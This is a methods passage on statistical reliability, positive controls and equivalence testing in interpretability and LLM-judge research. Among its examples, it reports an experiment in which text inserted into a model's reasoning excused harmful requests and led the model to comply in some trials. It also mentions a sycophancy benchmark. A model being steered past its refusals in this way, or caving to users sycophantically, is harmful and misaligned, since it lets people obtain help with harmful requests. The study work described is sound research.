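The usual way to estimate reliability is to measure everything twice. If the errors in the two rounds are independent and equally large, the correlation between the rounds is the reliability. The intraclass correlation extends this estimate to more than two rounds. Deciding what to repeat is the difficult part, because the comparison reveals only errors that change between rounds.

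#### Activations and feature scores

A researcher can estimate the feature's reliability in the doubt study by sampling two answers to each prompt and correlating the feature's mean activation on the first with its mean activation on the second. This is better than running the same text through the network twice, which gives nearly identical activations and suggests a reliability close to 1, but leaves out most of the noise in the study. If the claim is about questions and not their exact wording, the researcher should also reword the prompt for the second answer.

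Some studies need a score for how interpretable each SAE feature is, for example to test whether interpretable features are also useful. Researchers often get this score by having one language model describe the feature and another test the description on examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated this process with four scoring methods on features from two models. When they drew a new random set of example texts, the intraclass correlation of the scores was between −0.08 and 0.35. A slightly negative estimate means the scores had no detectable reliability. When they only paraphrased, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.93.

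Even at a reliability of 0.35, a perfect relationship between interpretability and some noise-free measure would appear as a correlation of only 0.59. But not every change in score is noise. Van der Ben and colleagues note that a feature scoring well on one body of text and badly on another may be specific to the first.

#### Probe scores

Retraining a probe can change its scores, so one check is to train two probes and compare them. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) did this with a model fine-tuned to play Charles Darwin, training one probe on the original model's activations and the other on the fine-tuned model's. The rank correlation between the two probes' scores on the paper's 14,400 statements was 0.99, so training noise was evidently tiny. But both probes were trained on the same four datasets and scored the same activations, so the comparison would not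 reveal an error they shared.

Reliability also depends on which cases the researcher compares. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports the accuracy of a syntax probe on seven models, each with three training seeds. The intraclass correlation calculated from those figures is about 0.93 for all seven models, but only about 0.2 for the three with the lowest accuracy. The averages for those three lie between 0.57 and 0.66, and changing the seed shifts the accuracy by a similar amount. Three models are far too few for a precise estimate, but a drop is expected because the same noise makes up a larger share of the variance when the real differences between cases are smaller.

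#### Ratings from a judge model

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models rate the same answers to 29 questions 50 times each, on a scale from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. The answers were deliberately close in quality, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4, so the correlations would probably be higher for a more varied set.

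A researcher can raise reliability by averaging several ratings of each answer. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = k × reliability / [1 + (k − 1) × reliability]

Four ratings of each answer would raise the error score's reliability from 0.7 to 0.90 and the doubt study's power from 74% to about 84%. Even a perfect error score would raise power only to about 88%, because noise in the feature would remain.

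Averaging removes only the errors that differ between ratings. If a judge always favours long answers, all 50 ratings will contain that error. Yagubyan also had the judges choose the better of two answers, and found that rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating the ratings with one wording would not reveal that source of error.

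High agreement between repeats does not guarantee high reliability. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge model scored 57 medical interactions twice. Its two ratings of risk level matched 88% of the time, but the intraclass correlation, which is the relevant figure for a correlation study, was 0.16. For another field, the ratings matched 84% of the time and the intraclass correlation was 0.83. The figure for risk level was probably low because nearly every interaction received the same rating, so the ratings could match without distinguishing one case from another.

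Some reliability statistics that need only one round of ratings may not measure the judge at all. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built answers that contained known subsets of a ten-item checklist and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark which items were present. On 180 answers, the judge marked 4.72% of the items incorrectly. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a common statistic for how consistently a test's items rank the people taking it. It was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct marks. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

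Anyone who took 0.52 as the judge's reliability would conclude that nearly half the variance was judge error. To measure that error, the researcher needs correct labels for some of the answers or ratings under several wordings of the instructions.

### Correcting for unreliability

A researcher who knows both reliabilities can estimate the noise-free correlation by dividing r by the square root of their product. For the doubt feature, this changes r from 0.06 to 0.09 and its interval from (−0.04, 0.16) to (−0.06, 0.24). The corrected interval includes 0.20, which the original excluded, so the null finding rules out less than it seemed to. The p-value is still 0.23 because the correction multiplies the estimate and its interval by the same factor, so it can't turn a null finding into a positive one.

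Noise can hide a strong relationship. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes* studies how the amounts of messenger RNA and protein in yeast are related, and finds a strong relationship after correcting for noise. It estimates reliability from replicate measurements and takes the fourth root of the product of all four correlations between two measurements of one quantity and two of the other. This method would be unsuitable for a null finding, because when the true correlation is near zero, some of the four correlations may be negative and the root may not exist.

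The correction is unstable when reliability is low, because the reliability estimates are noisy and dividing by a small number magnifies the error. Rouder and colleagues simulated experiments with a true correlation of 0.80 and realistic noise, and the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. About 10% were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The interval from −0.06 to 0.24 was calculated as if the reliabilities were exactly 0.6 and 0.7. An interval that accounted for their uncertainty would be wider, and the researcher could get one by bootstrapping the whole calculation, including the reliability estimates.

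The correction also goes wrong if the reliability estimate describes the wrong kind of error. Ellis notes that coefficient alpha (called KR-20 for yes-or-no items) is generally a lower bound on reliability, so using it can make the correction too large. With the correct marks from Zhu's experiment, this correction would raise a correlation by 38% even though the marks contain no errors. That could be reasonable only if the researcher wanted to generalise to a wider set of checklist items. Rerunning a judge with one prompt misses the errors the judge repeats, so the reliability estimate is too high and the correction too small.

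Borrowing a reliability from other studies is riskier still. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* criticises a well-known set of analyses that assumed a reliability of 0.60 for job-performance ratings because most of the original studies had not reported one. That assumption alone raises every correlation by 29%. A researcher who has no estimate should calculate the result for several plausible reliabilities and report them all.

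### Narrow samples and ceilings

A correlation can also be low because the cases in the sample are too similar, even if the researcher measures them perfectly. Suppose x predicts y along a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, and the researcher's sample covers only part of the range of x. The slope and the scatter do not change, but x now accounts for less of the variation in y. If u is the standard deviation of x in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the population, the correlation becomes:

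restricted correlation = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

If the correlation across varied models is ρ = 0.5, it falls to 0.15/√0.7725, or about 0.17, among models whose spread is only 30% as large (u = 0.3). A comparison of 32 varied models would have about an 84% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.5. With 32 of the less varied models, the chance would be about 15%, and reaching 80% would take about 267 models.

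The correlation of 0.17 is a mistake only if the researcher uses it to describe models in general, rather than just similar models. The doubt study would have this problem if all 400 prompts were about equally hard. Choosing prompts with a wider range of difficulty would fix it, but choosing only very easy and very hard prompts would make the correlation too high. With u = 1.5, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.65.

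A ceiling is a common cause of restricted range. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the AUC of probes on five models, which is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The best AUC was 1.0 for four of the models and 0.9997 for the fifth. The probes are excellent, but their scores vary too little across models to reveal a correlation with another property. On a second dataset, four models stayed above 0.99 and the smallest, Pythia-1.4B, fell to 0.91, so a correlation across the five would mostly compare Pythia with the rest. Edit scores like those in Hase and colleagues' study can also reach a ceiling, since an edit cannot do better than succeed completely.

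Scoring answers only as right or wrong weakens the measured correlation further. Suppose the underlying severity of error is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.20 with the feature, but the researcher records only whether it exceeds some threshold. If half the answers are wrong, the correlation with the recorded label is 0.16, and a study with 400 prompts has about 89% power. If the model gets 95% right, the correlation falls to 0.09 and power to 47%. Using harder prompts would raise power more than adding easy ones.

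### Curved and conditional relationships

Pearson's r measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be zero even when one quantity depends entirely on the other. If x follows a normal distribution centred on zero and y = x², each positive x has a matching negative x with the same y, so the correlation is zero. If only the positive values of x are included, the correlation is 0.94.

The doubt feature could plausibly have a relationship of this shape. Errors might be rare when the feature is inactive, because the question is easy, and rare again when it is highly active, because high activation leads the model to check its work. Most errors would then occur at moderate activation. A rank correlation would not help, since it also measures only how consistently errors rise or fall with activation. The researcher could plot the data, compare error scores across five bands of activation, or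 add the square of the activation to a regression. Each extra test adds to the number of comparisons the researcher must correct for.

A relationship may also exist only in some prompts. Suppose the feature has a correlation of 0.5 with error on mathematics questions, which make up a tenth of the prompts, and no correlation elsewhere. If the means and spreads are the same in both groups, the overall correlation is 0.05, and a test on 400 prompts has only a 17% chance of detecting it. A test on just the 40 mathematics questions would have about a 92% chance of detecting the correlation there. Opposite relationships can cancel completely, for example if the correlation is 0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half.

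If the researcher has reason to expect the feature to matter in mathematics, the planned test should use mathematics questions. If the researcher instead finds a subgroup by searching the data, the correlation in it needs to be tested on new prompts, just as it would for a feature found by screening.

### Instruments that could not have shown the effect

A positive control is a case with a known effect, run through the study's pipeline to check whether the pipeline can detect it. If the control fails, a null finding from that pipeline is not evidence against the hypothesis. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement failures from a research programme on how language models refuse harmful requests. Two of those failures, and another case from the same programme, show how a measurement can make an effect appear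 absent. All three cases mainly concern projections and interventions, but the same reasoning applies to correlations.

#### A positive control below the baseline

One question in the programme was whether the direction in a model's activations that separates refusing from complying is related to moral content. Reblitz-Richardson used texts with moral content to find three directions in the activations, treated the space they span as the model's moral subspace, and measured the fraction of another direction's length that lies within it. A low fraction for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal is unrelated to moral content.

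As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions and measured them in the same way as the refusal direction. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at the last token before the answer. These scores were below 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions with the same pattern of variation as the model's activations. Because the measurement could not distinguish known moral directions from random ones at this token, a low score for the refusal direction there could not show that moral content was absent.

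This happened because activations at this token effectively vary along only about 15 directions, compared with 40 or more at tokens within the request. In a 15-dimensional space, a random direction typically has about √(3/15), or 0.45, of its length in any given three-dimensional subspace, so even unrelated directions look related.

Reblitz-Richardson slightly overstates the result by writing that the control scored lower than a random direction does. The 0.557 figure is the 95th percentile for random directions, and a typical one would score near 0.45, about the same as the control. The conclusion still follows, because a control that scores like a typical random direction can't demonstrate absence.

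Low-dimensional activations don't always ruin the measurement. At the corresponding token in GPT-OSS-20B, the activations also varied along few directions, but the control scored 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48. The researcher therefore has to run the control at each position instead of relying on the number of dimensions alone.

#### A larger sample that would not have helped

In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations between runs on paired requests to test which information about the request changes the model's decision to refuse. The effect on refusal was clear in OLMo, but in Llama-3.1-8B it was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The obvious response was to run more pairs.

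Reblitz-Richardson used saved data from individual pairs to calculate the minimum detectable effect at different sample sizes. The analysis compared the fractions of the full effect that remained when the experiment copied only part of the activations. For Llama, the confidence interval for that comparison ran from −2.3 to 4.9, although each fraction should lie between 0 and 1. No feasible number of pairs would have made the comparison useful.

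Llama's refusal rate was already near its ceiling, at 83% to 100% of the relevant requests, so adding harmful content could hardly increase it. The full effect was therefore close to zero, and dividing by it gave wildly unstable fractions. Reblitz-Richardson discarded those results and instead tested removing harmful content, since refusal had room to fall.

A positive control helped distinguish this explanation from a fault in the copying. The same intervention consistently changed Llama's moral judgements about the requests, with an interval that excluded zero, so the copying worked but the refusal measure couldn't register a change.

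#### Zero flips in seven trials

Reblitz-Richardson inserted text at the start of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to see whether it would change the model's decision. The model refused harmless requests in 7 of 7 trials when the text suggested they were harmful, but complied with harmful requests in 0 of 7 when the text excused them. The inserted text seemed to change the decision only toward refusal.

A bootstrap interval around the zero had no width, but this doesn't show precision, because resampling seven zeros always gives seven zeros. When something never happens in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 3/n, which is 3/7 or 0.43 here. The rule overstates the bound in very small samples. The exact figure is 0.35, so the data don't rule out that the excusing text works a third of the time.

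Reblitz-Richardson later tried excuses ranging from weak to strong. The strong ones led the model to comply in 6 of 10 trials, and in 5 of 10 on a repeat. The paper attributes the original zero to a ceiling, since the model already refused these requests every time. Small numbers alone can't explain the difference, because if the first text had worked 60% of the time, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of seeing zero in seven. More likely, the first text was too weak to overcome a firm refusal. The zero was evidence only about whether that text could change the model's decision.

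All this evidence comes from one author's research programme on four models, and each of the six failures appeared in only one or two of them. The paper also covers only the failures that Reblitz-Richardson caught, so it can't show how often such checks miss a problem. It recommends running a positive control and stating the minimum detectable effect before claiming that an effect is absent. That advice rests on ordinary statistical reasoning and doesn't depend on how common these failures are.

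### Choosing a positive control

A positive control is more informative the more closely it follows the steps of the real test. For the doubt feature, it should use the same model, layer, prompts, sample size and method of pooling tokens. The outcome must also vary as much as it does in the real test. A control on prompts that the model gets wrong half the time doesn't show that the test works on prompts the model nearly always gets right.

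Different controls check different parts of the study. Correlating the same error score with another feature known to track errors tests whether the grader's ratings are good enough, but not whether averaging over tokens has hidden the doubt feature's signal. To test that, the researcher needs a property that the doubt feature is known to respond to, such as hedging language in the answer.

The known effect should also be about as large as the one the researcher hopes to detect or rule out. A control with a correlation of 0.6 would be significant about 80% of the time with only 20 prompts. Finding it with 400 prompts shows that the code runs and the data are in the right order, but it is almost no evidence that the study could detect a correlation of 0.10. Even without measurement noise, the study would detect a correlation that weak only about 52% of the time.

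Natural controls of the right size are hard to find, so researchers may have to make their own, for example by fine-tuning a model to have the effect. An easier method is to add an artificial signal to the recorded activations. The researcher slightly raises the feature's activation on tokens from worse answers, runs the full analysis, and repeats this with many random samples and several signal strengths. A signal that produces a correlation of 0.14 should give a significant result in about 80% of samples. If it does so in only half of them, the pipeline is losing signal in a way the power formula doesn't account for.

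The researcher must add the artificial signal before pooling the tokens, or the control will skip the pooling step. If the researcher uses the judge's own error scores to decide which answers are worse, the artificial signal will match those scores, including their mistakes, and the control will look better than the real test. Using answers that a person has checked avoids this problem, though it may limit the control to a smaller sample.

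## Showing that a correlation is too small to matter

A positive control can show that the doubt-feature study was able to detect a correlation, but it doesn't limit how large the feature's own correlation with error might be. A non-significant p-value doesn't either. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 10 prompts misses it about 87% of the time, so treating every non-significant result as evidence of absence would reward researchers for collecting less data. To claim that a correlation is negligible, a researcher has to state how large a correlation would matter and then show that the data exclude one of that size.

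### Significance at very large n

Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because they make even tiny correlations significant. With 400 independent prompts, r has to be about 0.10 to be significant. With 100,000, 0.006 is enough, and with a million, 0.002. Few pairs of internal measures have a true correlation closer to zero than that, because so much in a network depends on the same properties of the text, such as its length, language and topic. For example, a feature for French and a feature for legal terms will correlate if the legal texts in a sample are slightly less often in French than the rest, even if the features are otherwise unrelated, and a large enough sample will make that correlation significant.

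A correlation of 0.01 accounts for 0.01% of the variance, and a test on 100,000 prompts detects it about 89% of the time. Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, proves more generally that if a true effect is not zero but is too small to matter, a study with enough data will almost certainly find it significant and also show that it is negligible. With a stricter α, this only takes a somewhat larger sample.

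Significance also becomes less useful for picking out important effects. In one of Hait's examples, the true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and any effect below 0.2 in absolute value is negligible. The standard error is 1/√n, close to that of a small correlation, so the effects could be correlations between many features and an outcome. The share of significant effects that are negligible is lowest, at 82%, with about 98 observations. With more data it rises towards 95%, the share of all effects that are negligible, because nearly every effect becomes significant.

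### Choosing the smallest correlation that matters

The smallest effect size of interest is the smallest correlation that would matter for the question, and researchers should set it before seeing the data. Patra and Jha give the example of a school district testing a reading app, which decides before the study that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the cost of licences and teachers' time. The researcher studying the doubt feature has no such costs on which to base a threshold, and each of the usual alternatives has a weakness.

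The hypothesis itself would be the best source for the smallest correlation that matters. If a theory predicted that the doubt feature has a correlation of at least 0.2 with error, data that excluded correlations of 0.2 or more would count against the theory, even if a smaller correlation would be useful. But hypotheses about features rarely predict a number. "This feature tracks doubt" predicts only a positive correlation. When a hypothesis does predict a number, the number usually describes noise-free quantities, so the researcher has to allow for measurement noise. For the doubt feature, that would lower a prediction of 0.2 to 0.13.

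If somebody wants to use the feature as a monitor, they can base the margin on how well the monitor would work. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a person reviews the 10% of answers with the highest activation. If activation and the underlying severity of error follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.10 raises the share of wrong answers among those reviewed from 20% to about 25%. A correlation of 0.15 raises it to 28%, and one of 0.30 to 37%. Whether an increase to 28% is useful depends on how much work a review takes and how much harm a missed error does, so the same correlation may matter in a hospital but not in a word game.

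A margin on r is also unsuitable for rare features. The correlation between a feature active on only 1% of prompts and a balanced label cannot exceed 0.10, so a margin of ±0.15 would count every such feature as negligible, even one that could support a monitor with no false alarms. For steering, the margin should be a change in accuracy rather than a correlation, because a feature whose activation barely varies across prompts can have almost no correlation with error and still change the answers when a researcher amplifies it.

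Another option is to compare the feature with a rival predictor that is easy to measure, such as prompt length. A feature that is less correlated with error than the rival can still add information. For example, if prompt length has a correlation of 0.25 with error, the feature has a correlation of 0.15, and the two are uncorrelated with each other, their best linear combination has a correlation of 0.29 with error. The rival's correlation is also an estimate (from 400 prompts, 0.25 has a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.34). The result depends heavily on the choice of rival, since almost any feature can look important next to a weak one or negligible next to a strong one.

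Finally, a researcher can use the conventions of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 small, medium and large. They are familiar, and a researcher can't adjust them to suit a result. But Cohen meant them for behavioural research when nothing better was available, and they are unrelated to what a feature is for. Havaldar and colleagues relied on the convention for 0.3 to defend their null findings.

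Usefulness is the best basis for a margin when there is a definite use, even if the downsides are rough guesses. Without a definite use or a numerical prediction, reporting the interval and letting readers apply their own margins is more honest than borrowing one of Cohen's.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher assumes that the correlation is large enough to matter and tries to reject that. The standard method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. For a margin of ±Δ, it has three steps:

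1. Test the hypothesis that ρ is Δ or more, and reject it if r is far enough below Δ.
2. Test the hypothesis that ρ is −Δ or less, and reject it if r is far enough above −Δ.
3. Conclude that ρ lies inside the margin only if both tests reject at the 0.05 level. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two.

The researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If ρ is outside the margin, it is outside on only one side, and the test for that side wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time.

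A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval for r fits inside the margin. Each one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects when r is more than 1.645 standard errors inside the margin on Fisher's scale. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of r, so both tests reject exactly when the whole interval is inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

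For the doubt feature, with r = 0.06 and 400 independent prompts, the 90% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.14, which fits inside ±0.15 but not ±0.10. On Fisher's scale, r is 1.81 standard errors below 0.15 (p = 0.035) and 0.80 standard errors below 0.10 (p = 0.21). The conclusion therefore depends on the margin, and a researcher who saw the interval first could easily find reasons to prefer 0.15.

The result also depends on the rest of the design. If the 400 prompts came from 40 templates and carried only as much information as 123 independent prompts, the 90% interval would run from −0.09 to 0.21, and the test would fail because the interval extends beyond ±0.15. If the prompts were independent but the researcher wanted to bound the noise-free correlation, dividing the interval's endpoints by √(0.6 × 0.7) would give −0.03 to 0.22, and the test would fail again.

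#### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

The sample-size formula resembles the one for detecting a correlation. If ρ is zero, the test can fail on either side. For 80% power, each side can fail only 10% of the time, so the distance from zero to the margin must be 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors:

n = 3 + [2.93 / atanh(Δ)]²

| Margin | Prompts needed if ρ is zero | Prompts needed if ρ is half the margin |
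|---|---|---|
| ±0.10 | 854 | 2,447 |
| ±0.15 | 378 | 1,073 |
| ±0.20 | 211 | 593 |
| ±0.30 | 92 | 249 |

The prompt counts in the middle column are usually too low because they assume a true correlation of exactly zero, which is seldom the case. If ρ is 0.05, showing that it is below 0.10 takes nearly three times as many prompts as it would if ρ were zero.

With 400 prompts, the researcher had an 83% chance of passing with a margin of ±0.15 if ρ was zero, but only a 28% chance with ±0.10. Passing was impossible with a margin below about ±0.08 because, as Hait points out, an interval cannot fit inside a margin narrower than its own half-width.

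With 400 prompts, even the best possible method does little better than guessing when the margin is very small. Suppose the researcher wanted only to tell correlations of 0.01 or less from correlations of 0.03 or more. By Hait's formula for the best possible rule, the worst-case rates of the two kinds of error add up to about 0.93, compared with 1 for always giving the same answer without looking at the data.

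### The interval after the data are in

Once the data are in, the confidence interval is more informative than the planned power, because planned power is the same whatever r turns out to be. This applies to equivalence tests as well as ordinary ones. A study with an 83% chance of passing an equivalence test at ±0.15 may still find r = 0.09, with a 90% interval from 0.01 to 0.17. That correlation isn't significant, but the study fails the equivalence test because the interval extends past 0.15.

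With an interval and a margin, a reader can sort results in a way that neither the p-value nor the power allows. Hait uses this rule: an effect is meaningful if the whole interval lies outside the margin, negligible if the whole interval lies inside it, and unresolved otherwise. For a margin of ±0.10:

| Prompts | r | p-value for ρ = 0 | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.06 | 0.23 | −0.02 to 0.14 | Unresolved |
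| 400 | 0.01 | 0.84 | −0.07 to 0.09 | Negligible |
| 400 | 0.20 | below 0.001 | 0.12 to 0.28 | Meaningful |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Negligible, though not zero |

A researcher who went by significance alone would put the last result with the third and the first with the second.

### Bounds taken from the data

Some researchers report the smallest margin at which their data would have passed, instead of fixing one in advance. For the doubt feature, that margin is ±0.142, from the end of the 90% interval further from zero. It is still a valid bound, since a bound built this way will exceed the absolute value of the true correlation in at least 95% of repeated samples. But every null finding passes at some margin, so passing at one taken from the data doesn't by itself show that the correlation is too small to matter, and researchers still have to judge whether 0.142 is small.

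In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied how scores change when a newer version of a language model takes over judging research proposals. For their null findings, they reported the smallest margins that would pass an equivalence test. They call these "exclusion bounds" rather than declarations of equivalence because they had not fixed a smallest effect size of interest. They add that a finding is inconclusive if its bound is larger than any margin one could defend.

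One of Zhang and Yang's null findings concerns 40 proposals that a separate model had revised over six rounds with feedback from a judge. They measured how much of each proposal's gain disappeared when a judge from another family scored it, and correlated this loss with how strongly the proposal's original score had depended on the judge version. The correlation was 0.156 (p = 0.34), with a bound of ±0.41 and a minimum detectable correlation of 0.43.

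A true correlation of 0.3 or even 0.4 would fit these data, so the finding is inconclusive by the paper's own rule. An appendix still describes the gains as "not threshold-linked", the kind of claim that the caveat about exclusion bounds warns against. The same sentence gives the bound, so a careful reader can correct for the wording.

### Bayes factors for a null

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the data. If the data are six times as probable under ρ = 0 as under the rival hypothesis, the Bayes factor is 6 in favour of zero. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can therefore support the hypothesis that ρ is zero. The probability that ρ is zero depends on both the Bayes factor and how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand.

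"ρ is not zero" is too vague to make any data probable or improbable. The researcher has to add a prior, which states how likely each size of correlation would be if the hypothesis were true. A simple choice is a normal distribution for atanh(ρ), centred on zero with standard deviation τ. Let k = τ²(n − 3), and let t be the number of standard errors between the result and zero. Then:

Bayes factor for zero = √(1 + k) × exp[−½ t² k / (1 + k)]

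The first factor grows with τ and n, because a wide prior gives much of its probability to large correlations that the data contradict. The second shrinks as the result moves away from zero. For the doubt feature, t is 1.20 and n is 400:

| τ | Half of the correlations expected to lie within | Bayes factor for zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.07 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | ±0.20 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | ±0.32 | 4.9 |

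Many researchers treat Bayes factors below 3 as inconclusive. By that standard, the same results from 400 prompts are inconclusive for someone who expected a small correlation but moderately support zero for someone who expected a large one, because a correlation near zero is more surprising to the second person. A Bayes factor is therefore hard to interpret without its prior, and a researcher can strengthen the case for zero by choosing an implausibly wide prior.

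Support for a correlation of exactly zero is also different from support for a negligible one, as Patra and Jha stress. With 10,000 prompts and r = 0.03, an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 passes easily. But the Bayes factor with τ = 0.3 is about 3 against zero, because the data suggest a correlation that is tiny but real. A Bayes factor can instead compare correlations inside a margin with those outside it, which is closer to an equivalence test but still needs a prior.

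#### A null finding with both

Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, report both an equivalence test and a Bayes factor for the same null. They were checking a benchmark of sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in when a user contradicts it. The benchmark's prompts include an instruction to answer concisely, and they tested whether moving it from the user's objection to the original question changes how often the model adopts the user's answer. They were comparing averages, but the same reasoning applies to a correlation.

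For the small model Qwen3-4B, the move changed the rate by 0.7 percentage points across 196 questions. The equivalence test, with a margin of ±4.5 points fixed in advance, passed narrowly (p = 0.0415). The Bayes factor was 11.89 in favour of no effect, which sounds much more decisive than the equivalence test.

They don't state the prior behind that figure. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. With that standard error, a common default prior gives a Bayes factor of about 12, so they may well have used it. Under that prior, half of all real effects would be larger than about 22 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the other model they tested this way, the effect was 5.1 points. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 5 points would reduce the Bayes factor to about 2.4. The equivalence test doesn't depend on a prior, so it is the better evidence here, even though its p-value is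 unimpressive.

The two methods can also disagree. In another comparison, Gupta and colleagues tested whether naming the user's preferred answer matters when the objection already names it. With the strongest form of objection, the Bayes factor was 3.95 in favour of no effect. But the estimate was 4.3 points from an effective sample of 28, and the smallest margin the result could pass was ±9.0 points, twice the margin they had used for Qwen3-4B. An effect of 8 points could easily be real and would matter to anyone comparing models.

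### A very tight bound on what models report about themselves

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) makes an unusually strong null claim. The study tested whether language models can detect alterations to their internal computation. In each intervention trial, Ferrara changed some activations while the model processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. A matched sham trial used the same benchmark question but left the activations unchanged. A model that always answers "yes" would be right on every intervention trial, so only a difference between the two conditions is evidence of detection.

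The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same statistic as the AUC that researchers use to score probes. Here it is the probability that a random intervention trial gets a higher score than a random sham trial, counting a tie as half, so 0.5 is chance. For a yes-or-no answer it reduces to:

AUROC = 0.5 + (share of "yes" on interventions − share of "yes" on shams) / 2

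An AUROC of exactly 0.5 therefore corresponds to zero correlation between the answer and the condition.

Over 11,216 matched pairs, the AUROC was 0.5007, and the shares of "yes" differed by 0.0014, or about 16 answers. The 95% interval excluded chance, so this would have counted as a discovery under an ordinary significance test. Ferrara ran TOST in reverse to find the smallest equivalence margin the data support, and got 0.11 percentage points of AUROC at the 0.05 level and 0.15 points at the 0.0001 level. These are exclusion bounds, but the lack of a margin fixed in advance does little harm here because it is hard to imagine a defensible margin that small. Ferrara argues that no monitoring scheme could use a signal that puts one extra pair in a thousand in the right order.

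To check that the experiment could have detected an effect, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to report this type of change. The copy made no mistakes on 100 trials with kinds of intervention absent from its training and 100 sham trials. This shows that the prompts and scoring work, at least for a very large effect.

For the other check, Ferrara trained linear probes on the activations to tell interventions from shams. At the altered layer, the probes were right on 95.8% of held-out cases for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. At later layers, they made no errors on 48 held-out cases. The interventions therefore left a trace that the models could in principle have reported.

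#### Where the precision comes from

The bound is much tighter than 11,216 pairs would normally allow. If each answer were an independent coin flip, the standard error of the AUROC would be about 0.33 percentage points. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 points, which is possible only if the two answers in a pair almost always match. If the pairs are independent of each other, the answers differed in roughly two dozen of them.

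This is a real finding, because the intervention hardly ever changed the answer. But the precision comes from the answers' lack of variation, not from a sensitive measurement. If a model always answers "no", every pair is a tie, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and resampling the data gives an interval of zero width, even with only ten pairs.

Qwen comes close to that case. In a separate, smaller set of trials covering eight models, it answered "no" on all 94 intervention trials and all 96 sham trials that produced a usable answer. The rule of three gives a more realistic bound here than resampling does. With no changed answers in 94 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, which allows an AUROC of up to 0.516. That bound is ten times looser than the headline bound.

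Ferrara recognises the problem for single groups of trials, noting that a zero-width interval there reflects a lack of variation, not a precisely estimated zero. But pairs with identical answers still enter the pooled bound as ties, which pull the estimate towards 0.5 and narrow the interval. If one model had an AUROC of 0.60 over 1,000 pairs, adding 9,000 pairs from models with constant answers would give a pooled AUROC of 0.51.

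The separate estimates were 0.5005 for Qwen and 0.5011 for Mistral, so pooling did not hide a capable model here. Pooling did distort the study's other measure, d′, which compares the two shares of "yes" answers on a normal scale. The d′ is 0.017 for Qwen alone and 0.022 for Mistral alone, but only 0.0039 when the two are pooled. Qwen nearly always answered "no" and Mistral nearly always "yes", so the pooled shares fall near the middle of the range, where the same small difference gives a smaller d′. A separate bound for each model would have avoided both this distortion and the risk of hiding a capable model.

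The 11,216 pairs also come from only these two models, but the paper's conclusion applies the bound to all eight. The other six contributed between 10 and 88 pairs each. For Phi-4, which answered "yes" in about 30% of intervention trials, 88 pairs could be too few to rule out an AUROC several points from chance.

How the study treated unusable answers matters even more. The main analysis drops a pair if either answer is unusable. If unusable answers instead count as no report of a change, the pooled d′ moves from 0.004 to −0.122, mostly because interventions made answers unusable more often than shams did. With about a third of answers being "yes", that is an AUROC roughly 2 points below chance, more than ten times the 0.15-point bound, which covers only sampling error under one scoring rule. Ferrara reports this shift and takes neither sign as evidence of detection, which seems right.

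#### The confidence attached to a constant answer

In the smaller set of trials, the models also rated their confidence in their answers. Qwen always answered "no", but its average confidence was 0.86 on shams and 0.62 on interventions, and its confidence separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval from 0.57 to 0.72). So reports that looked uninformative may have contained a moderate signal. One explanation is that the intervention made the model less sure, but never enough for it to answer "yes". Running more trials would not reveal such a signal if the researcher recorded only yes-or-no answers.

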